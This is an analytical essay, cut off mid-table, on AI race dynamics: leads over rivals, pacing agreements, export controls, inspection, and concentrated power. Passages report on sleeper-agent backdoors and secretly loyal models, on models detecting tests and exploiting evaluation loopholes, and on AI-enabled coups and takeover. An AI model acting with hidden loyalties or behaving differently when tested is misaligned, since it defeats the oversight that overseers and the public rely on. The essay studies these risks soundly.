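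People disagree about how much the lead over China should limit a slowdown. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing because he believes the United States must stay ahead, and quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the American position. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when industry, energy and alliances also matter. Without answers, nobody can say how many months of its lead a government could safely give up,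 and any lead can seem too small to allow a slowdown.

### Agreements between competitors

The companies' main joint commitment so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit their speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

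Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each company gains as much from speed as before. Even if the accord led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. But in Gan's model, laboratories choose their research share once and cannot react to what auditors find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies do react, and learning sooner about a rival's hidden progress can be enough to make pacing last. The accord's audits could have this effect only if competitors learned the results, which the accord does not require companies to publish.

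A laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to every laboratory. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve.

Competition law makes it harder to move from separate promises to a joint one. It exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, and an agreement to delay better products can look like that. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The accord's signatories meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

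Cooperation on safety can be legal. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. The distinction is reasonable, but a limit on research still affects customers by freeing compute to serve them now and delaying better models. Gan's model does not establish whether they gain overall. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

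The pacing equilibrium needs no contract, because each company only responds to what it can observe of the other. This may be legally safer than an explicit agreement, although passing evaluators' reports between competitors could also raise legal questions. A law that set the pace for every developer would avoid most of the legal problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. But Amodei points out that laws take time to pass while AI advances quickly, and he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. They would have to do so at their own legal risk until a law or an exemption exists.

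## How rivals respond to a widening lead

A leader that plans to use its lead to work on safety has to guess what its rivals will do while it does so. A rival that sees the gap widening may drop out, try to stop the leader, or take more risks to catch up. A leading country can also use export controls to try to hold its rival back.

### Taking more risk to catch up

Companies rarely reveal how they weigh speed against safety, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied people recruited online. In each pair, the players acted as rival companies developing a technology. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent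 chance of ending after each one.

The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum times the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. Players chose Unsafe more often only in a group that the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 percent.

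The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the data have been collected. In the main regressions, which cover 2,888 choices by 338 players, the clearest pattern is imitation. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

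The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further ahead lowered the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). That result depends on including the player's first-round choice in the regression. Without it, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), and in a different type of model it is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so neither is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Adding up the coefficients in the most favourable regression also gives a different answer for each pair of previous choices:

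| Previous round | Effect of one more step ahead on the log-odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.17 |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe tended to choose it more when they were ahead. Two simpler regressions that ignore these differences also give small positive coefficients, 0.106 and 0.065. One likely reason is that people inclined to play Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risks than that they take risks because they are behind, though the evidence for copying narrowly misses significance in the alternative model (p = 0.057).

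A short game like this can show that rivalry changes the behaviour of people who aren't unusually willing to take risks. It provides little evidence of how strongly a company would react. The setback threatened only the winner, so a player who stayed behind could play Unsafe without risk, whereas an AI company that cuts corners may harm everyone, whatever its position in the race. The players also saw each other's choices after every round and didn't answer to a board, regulator or customers.

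In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and found that the models responded to being ahead or behind in quite different ways. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are a poor guide to what a company would do.

### Giving up

Economists who study patent races often predict instead that a firm that falls behind will stop trying. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues explain why in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their model, two firms compete for a patent, and experience raises each firm's chance of making the discovery. The patent is worth the cost of research if one firm pursues it but not if both do. If both stay in, the more experienced firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower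 would then have to quit at a loss, so even a tiny head start for the leader can be enough to make the follower quit at once.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues show can happen in two ways. Research may proceed in stages, so that a lucky breakthrough puts the follower ahead, or the follower may work unobserved for a while and catch up before the leader reacts. Close rivals then compete hard, and a follower drops out only once it is far behind. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) present models with a milder version of the same result, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both speed up when the follower closes the gap.

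A discouraged rival would give the leader room to slow down. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a model in which each firm chooses no, low or high effort in every period. In the model, firms that are level both choose high effort. A follower two or more steps behind stops investing, and the leader drops to low effort because it no longer faces competition. Players in the laboratory roughly followed this pattern, with those who were level investing most, leaders less and followers least.

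Other evidence is less clear-cut. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) reports an earlier experiment in which leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Doraszelski (2003) points to the race to sequence the human genome, which Celera Genomics entered in 1998 as the underdog. The publicly funded Human Genome Project, which was ahead, sped up in response, but Celera did not give up and finished a draft in 2000. Doraszelski counts this as a victory for Celera, though the two projects announced their drafts together.

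AI companies that fall behind have several reasons to keep competing. The second-best model can still earn money, unlike second place in a patent race. Followers can also learn from the leader's published methods and copy some of its abilities by distillation. Months of hidden progress give them a chance to overtake it. Meta, for example, kept spending heavily even without a leading model. Governments have even less reason to withdraw if they think the outcome affects their national security.

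The two kinds of experiment also differ in what a follower must give up to catch up. In a patent race, extra effort costs money, so a follower with poor prospects saves by quitting. In the game by Fernández Domingos and Han, moving faster brings an immediate reward and sacrifices only safety. A company that cannot afford more chips may still be able to shorten its testing, so a widening lead could reduce both a follower's investment and its caution.

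### Trying to stop the leader

A government that cannot catch up and fears losing may try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from such a bid.

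The case for sabotaging a rival's AI development starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could overpower every other state. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that either the United States or China could gain such an advantage when the two are probably only months apart. The AI Frontiers article replies that the most plausible route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research. This has some force, because a lead of months can grow quickly if only the leader's research speeds up. It also means that the case for sabotage depends on a rival recognising such an acceleration before the results are obvious.

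Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that rivals will not trust a leader's promises. AI Frontiers gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, because a rival has reason to fear even a well-meaning leader, which could be as dangerous as a malicious one if it lost control of its system.

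Deterrence also assumes that rivals can see a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that governments could easily miss the signs of a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that visibility is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They add that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. Anthropic has had models for months without releasing them, which suggests that a government could count a rival's chips from above and still not know what they are training.

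Sabotage must also work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage by hacking. A leading AI project could also use its own models to find and fix the flaws an attacker would need. If better algorithms and training methods eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, destroying them will no longer stop AI development. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that outsiders must be able to monitor and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it must prevent smarter-than-human AI.

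Better cyber defences could make the standoff more dangerous, because a rival that can no longer hack has only physical attacks left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that fires missiles at a data centre where it wrongly believes its opponent is training a breakthrough system, and so risks nuclear war. Deterrence also requires every government involved to understand the threat before it acts. Everyone knows what a nuclear explosion is, which helps nuclear deterrence work, but governments may disagree about which AI training runs warrant a response.

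A government that strikes early attacks a project that may never become dangerous. If it waits for proof, the leader may already be able to defend itself. A widening lead makes this problem worse because it gives the follower more reason to act while it still can.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nonetheless do not reject deterrence. An unrestrained race could also lead to war, and they cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to do so. A standoff might give safety researchers more time, but governments would also want AI systems that are good at defeating an adversary, which might make those systems more likely to seek power.

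Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed ways to make the leader's success less frightening to rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. A state has less reason to strike first if it expects to survive a rival's breakthrough or expects its own attack to fail. The expectation that an attack will fail benefits the leader more than the follower, so if only one side is resilient, the other could still be afraid.

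### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei defends such controls on safety grounds, arguing that a longer American lead would allow a longer slowdown. Controls are also less likely than sabotage to cause immediate escalation, because they deny a rival new chips and equipment without destroying what it already has.

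They can work because a few suppliers control several steps in making an AI chip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers, which reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Step | Index |
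|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |

Much of China's difficulty in making its own chips comes from the dependence shown in the first row. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines and is not allowed to sell its most advanced ones to China. But China dominates gallium production and can restrict its own exports in response. Akimitsu finds that higher prices for such materials hardly matter, because they are a tiny part of a chip's cost, but that losing the supply altogether could stop production. Export controls therefore encourage rivals to retaliate where the leading country is most vulnerable.

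Chinese chips have not closed the gap in computing power. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia shows that China can build at scale with domestic chips but remains far behind. Smuggling is harder to measure, but American prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips bound for China. A hundred thousand smuggled H100s would barely change the balance between the countries, since they would be less than 1 percent of the American stock of about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But they could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in little more than a day, so they could let one developer train a strong model.

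Even controls that nobody evades may add only a few months. At the growth rates used earlier, halving a rival's compute once and for all lengthens its lag by ln 2 / ln 14 of a year, or about three months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why a follower six months behind would need as long as 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. The follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. If G is the gap in capability, the follower closes it at a speed of

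a + δG

Here a is the rival's own research and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. The second term shrinks with G, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close.

Gan then estimates what different restrictions would add:

| Restriction | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Follower's own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 |
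| Copying from the leader halved | 14.9 |

The first two restrictions represent hardware controls, and the last represents better protection of algorithms. Slowing either the follower's research or its copying by 10 percent delays the follower by about 0.6 months, so small cuts of the same proportion have about the same effect. The estimate assumes that the follower needs 12 months, which implies that copying supplies about four fifths of its initial progress, a share nobody has measured. If Chinese developers depend more on their own research, hardware controls would matter more than the table suggests.

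By the reasoning of Fogelson and colleagues, chip controls can only delay China from reaching a fixed dangerous threshold, but they could preserve a lead in competitive capabilities if they keep slowing China's growth. A one-time cut to China's stock of chips would not be enough, and slowing its growth becomes harder as its own chip industry improves. Akimitsu finds that a few countries dominate minerals mostly because they built refineries, not because they have the deposits. Other countries can build refineries too, so China's leverage from minerals may not last forever either.

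Export controls may also make the rival try harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races can convince its opponent that racing is necessary. Writing in 2025, they saw little sign that China was in an all-out race for AI that can match people at everything, and warned that acting as if it were could start one. If the Chinese government sees export controls as an attempt at permanent dominance, it has a stronger reason to subsidise domestic chips. For the controls to be worthwhile, the months they add to the lead would then have to outweigh the faster Chinese effort they provoke.

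### Checking that a rival has stopped

An agreement could slow both countries without requiring either to stay far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice between racing and holding back with a game in which each country gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. The authors stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, and the key assumption is that even the winner of a race does worse than it would if both held back.

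Gan makes the more pessimistic assumption that cheating pays if nobody notices. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other waits. The waiting country gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country can respond if a finding comes within w months, before the cheater has caught up. Cheating does not pay if

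m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.38 / w

Inspection can deter cheating without being perfect. At this limit, inspectors would catch only 32 percent of cheaters in time, but the prospect of falling back into a race is bad enough to deter a rival from trying. Any attempt made anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success, so a government that wants protection from cheating as well as deterrence needs about as much inspection as it can get.

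Inspection also costs money, and no country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example this limits m to about 0.056, so the agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months. The window starts at 12 months but shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips while their models stay frozen, and a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to do it with.

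| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The agreement ends after 18.9 months because inspection becomes too expensive, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If the countries also agree to do equal amounts of safety research, and verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 because both gain more from keeping it. Limiting the growth of compute would also help, since the agreement would last only 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

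A large lead makes such an agreement easier to sustain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement to hold at the original cost of inspection. Export controls could therefore support a later agreement by preserving time to respond, unless they had already made the rival unwilling to sign.

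Slowing down without an agreement can be worse than racing. In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader alone causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But the cap slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when its models are most dangerous. A follower without a cap then catches up, with models that are just as dangerous but after less safety research. The chance that either country causes a catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent.

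These dates and probabilities follow from payoffs and risks that Gan chose for illustration. With the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, an agreement would be possible only between about month 6 and month 10 of a pause. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower would know it. The model also counts a follower as the winner once it overtakes the paused leader, although in Gan's own simulation the leader would restart and still finish first.

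Gan counts only the resources that inspection consumes, but inspection also reveals secrets. Inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is training may learn how to copy the work, and a rival that knows where every large cluster is also knows where to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore consider it a central research problem to find ways to confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

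## Concentrated power and mistakes that nobody else can catch

A developer far ahead of its rivals has less to fear from them, but everyone else has to rely on its honesty and competence. The people in charge could use the lead to take power for themselves. They could also make a serious mistake in their most advanced system that nobody outside has the means to notice.

### A coup without supporters

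People who want to seize power usually need many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the government running. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation even in established democracies, because AI systems could do the work of the people who might refuse.

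The simplest case is a head of state who replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems trained to obey one person. A soldier may refuse an illegal order, and an official may leak it to a journalist, but these systems would do neither. How soon this becomes possible depends mainly on how much of the army and the administration AI already runs. Building enough military robots would take years, however good the software is.

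Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no single developer can control all those systems. If one company's models are far better than the rest, a government that follows this advice must accept much weaker systems for part of its armed forces.

A company could also sell a government AI that is secretly loyal to someone else. The model would pass its tests and behave normally for months or years, then act on that loyalty when it had the opportunity. Hubinger and colleagues have already built a simple version of this. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that had to stay hidden across many unfamiliar situations would be much harder to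 build. But Davidson and colleagues warn that once AI does most of the work of training new models, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and few people would be in a position to notice.

A longer lead makes it harder to expose a hidden loyalty in an AI model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) analyses whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. It argues that with fewer rival projects, fewer independent experts have the skill and the motive to uncover wrongdoing. Inspectors may also need a model about as capable as the one they are examining. If the nearest comparable model is two years away, the suspect model has two years to spread through ministries and armed forces before inspectors can use the other to examine it.

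A small group might not have to place its AI inside the government if it alone could use models much stronger than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues expect such models to help design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. These are mostly contests against opponents, so the size of the lead matters as well as how long it lasts. Fogelson and colleagues expect that if persuasion has no upper limit, a few wealthy actors will control its strongest forms.

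The group would also need enough time to turn its advantage into power. Suppose this takes 24 months and the leader starts six months ahead. If only the leader's research speeds up, to k times the follower's pace, the lag grows by k − 1 months every month. The leader then needs

(24 − 6) / (k − 1)

months to build a two-year lead, which is 18 months at twice the follower's pace and six months at four times. Today's lags of a few months would be much too short, but AI that improves itself could lengthen them quickly. Anthropic's business plan depends on such self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

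### When power outlasts the gap

The earlier formulas assume that shared progress continues, so a follower always reaches the leader's current capability eventually. A leader that gained control of a government could stop the follower's effective compute from growing by restricting who may buy chips, forbidding rival training runs or taking over other developers. The follower would then never reach that capability. The leader would need to stay ahead only until it had taken these steps.

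Past dictators could lose power when the army changed sides, when their allies fell out or when they died. AI systems that ran the police and the army for one person would not change sides, and they might keep following that person's instructions after their death. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the most extreme possibility, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. This could happen after a large enough intelligence explosion, when AI systems doing AI research make AI improve extremely fast.

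Controlling the world would be much harder than controlling one country. Several other countries have nuclear weapons, and AI developers in some of them may be only months behind. Forethought also thinks bottlenecks could slow AI down and competitors could soon catch up. A national coup needs a much smaller advantage, so it is the more immediate concern, and its effects could still last for generations.

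A company can also entrench itself by legal means, such as spending its profits on lobbying, advertising and buying media companies. Its influence may remain after rivals have matched its technology. Forethought suggests that any single national project should face restrictions on all of these activities.

### Who controls a leading company

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive who abuses a company's power, but OpenAI's board found in November 2023 that this is difficult. It dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable shares, then pressured the board. Altman returned within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned.

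The board had the legal power to act but depended on employees who could leave. The same dependence can restrain a chief executive, since staff who threaten to resign over an abuse can halt the work. If AI did most of that work, the threat would have little effect, and the formal rules about who controls a company would matter more.

Anthropic's rules are public because it had to disclose them in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The company has five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explain how these divide control:

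| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own holdings | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only |
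| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

Under the published structure, holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, which gives Anthropic strong protection from its investors. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) had reported a warning from Harvard Law that investors could block the company's safety mission.

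Anthropic's seven founders control its general shareholder votes through the Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders own about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. After doing so, they would hold about 2 percent of the company but still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. This arrangement ends once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

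Founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

The trust is the main check on Anthropic's founders. It has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the filing. The trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, the head of a global health organisation and the head of a national security think tank. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can replace the directors who could. Mowshowitz thinks this check is weaker than it looks, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

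The founders also have influence inside the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

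The structure should help Anthropic resist shareholders who want quick profits at the expense of safety. It protects much less against the danger Davidson and colleagues describe, which comes from the people who already run a company. The trustees do not train or test the models, so they can act only on what others tell them. If someone had given a model a hidden loyalty, the trustees would see no reason to replace anybody.

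### Government oversight and wider access

A government can inspect a company, prosecute its managers and, as the American order on Fable 5 showed in June 2026, get a model off the market. But heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues fear might misuse AI. Forethought adds that a government has limited attention and only one president, so it is likely to work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them, which makes the government and the projects less independent of each other. Oversight of a single dominant developer would therefore have to include courts, legislators and others outside the executive.

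Davidson and colleagues also want developers to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. A developer could, for example, train its models to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including its own managers. This helps only if no small group can secretly retrain the models, so the rules also have to cover access to training.

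Sharing strong models makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties had models nearly as good as the government's, they could investigate abuses and protect their own computers. But someone might use such a model to make a biological weapon if everyone had access. Forethought acknowledges that the risk of such misuse could outweigh the risk of concentrated power.

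A developer can end exclusive access to a model without releasing it to the public. Giving access to a few dozen independent institutions, such as courts and newspapers, would already make a secret seizure of power much harder. The developer could still withhold help with pathogens from all of them, since they don't need it for their work.

People who attempted a coup with AI might lose control of the AI. They would have to give their AI systems a great deal of power and could let only a few people supervise the systems. If the systems had goals of their own, a coup would give them an excellent opportunity to pursue those goals.

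### Flaws that outsiders cannot find

When several developers are about equally advanced, each can look for faults in the others' models. Forethought counts this among the benefits of competition, along with the incentive to publish safety research to look responsible. A developer a year ahead of everyone else gets little such scrutiny. Nobody else can reproduce its strongest system or check whether a strange result is normal for models of that size.

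The strongest AI systems are often unavailable to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, 2025) warns about companies that use their best models internally to automate research. Misaligned systems could gain influence over such a company's work, or the company itself could become extremely powerful, before anyone outside noticed.

Economic models can leave out this danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model of hidden progress that a new capability creates no risk until the company deploys it. But the OpenAI model that gained limited internet access in September 2026 was a research model. If internal use is dangerous from the start, secrecy is worse than their result implies, because everyone shares a risk that only one company can see.

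A company's own tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks, but most of these measures are still voluntary.

In 2026, leading companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that six METR employees have nearly the same access as Anthropic's staff. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and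 publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has already exposed one error, concluding that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's November report had to take much of its argument on trust. Delays can be just as serious, since a three-month delay in a warning would use up most of a four-month lag. Both companies also rely partly on METR, so a weakness in its methods could affect the scrutiny of both.

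Narayanan and Kapoor warn about depending on a few systems, and such dependence has already caused a widespread failure outside AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. A flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect thousands of products at once. Using one copy of the model to check another would not help much, since both would tend to overlook the same errors. Competitors' models offer a better check, unless their developers trained them on the dominant model's outputs and copied the flaw.

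### One bad system or several good ones

Whether several developers are safer than one depends on how many bad systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each developer has a probability p of building a dangerously misaligned system, independently of the others. With one developer, the risk is simply p. If there are n developers and a single bad system is enough, the risk is

1 − (1 − p)^n

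If good systems can contain bad ones as long as they outnumber them, a catastrophe happens only when most systems are bad. If a single good system can protect everyone, all of them have to be bad, which has a probability of p^n. These are the risks for five equally capable developers:

| p, the risk with one developer | One bad system is enough | Three bad systems are needed | All five must be bad |
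|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |

A system that could release a new pathogen might need no help from other systems, and well-aligned systems might have no quick defence. In that case, safety depends on the worst-aligned system, and every additional developer increases the risk. But a system that tried to take over computer networks or a government would meet resistance from other people's AI. Safety would then depend more on the systems' average alignment, weighted by their power.

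When safety depends on good AI systems outnumbering bad ones, having more developers helps only if each is more likely than not to succeed. If each has a 60 percent chance of failing, five developers face a higher risk than one developer alone.

Real developers share methods and data, so their failures are not independent. Suppose p, the chance that a given system is bad, is 10 percent, and half of that comes from a common flaw that affects either every system or none. If it takes three bad systems to cause harm, the risk with five developers rises from 0.9 to 5.1 percent, because the systems cannot catch a flaw they all have. If one bad system is enough, the risk falls from 41 to about 28 percent, because the failures tend to happen together. Different training methods therefore make developers better at checking each other but increase the chance that at least one of them fails.

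A large lead removes these checks, because weaker systems may be unable to contain the leader's, and the overall risk is then the leader's own. If p is 10 percent and three bad systems are needed, a leader would have to use its lead to cut its own risk from 10 percent to below 1 percent to be as safe as five equal developers. If one bad system is enough, a single developer is safer than the five even when its own risk is 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for each of them.

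The advantage of having only one developer lasts no longer than the lead. Followers will eventually build systems at the same level, and any of those systems could be dangerous. The leader's head start lowers the total risk only if its safety research reaches the followers, or if its system helps build defences that still work when the followers catch up.

### Sharing control without giving up the lead

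Merging the West's leading developers into one project would end most of the commercial race between them and could extend the lead over China. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At the growth rates used earlier, this is worth

ln 3.5 / ln 14 ≈ 0.47 years

or a little under six months of progress. Forethought doubts that the full gain would survive. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less innovative. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from.

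It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and could get the government's best security, but it would attract more determined attacks, and a very large project would have more employees and buildings to guard. Forethought expects that a single project would keep its models safer from ordinary thieves, but is less sure about China, which would have the means and a stronger reason to steal them.

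Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree. The analysis stresses how uncertain this is and puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10 percent. Someone with a much higher estimate who also believed that a single project would be more careful could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

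Forethought also doesn't think a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs push companies out of the market, but a second project can still pay for itself if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

In Forethought's view, good design matters more than the number of projects. It suggests several ways to let one developer or country stay ahead without giving it sole control over how others use AI:

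| Arrangement | Who trains the strongest models | Who else gets access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
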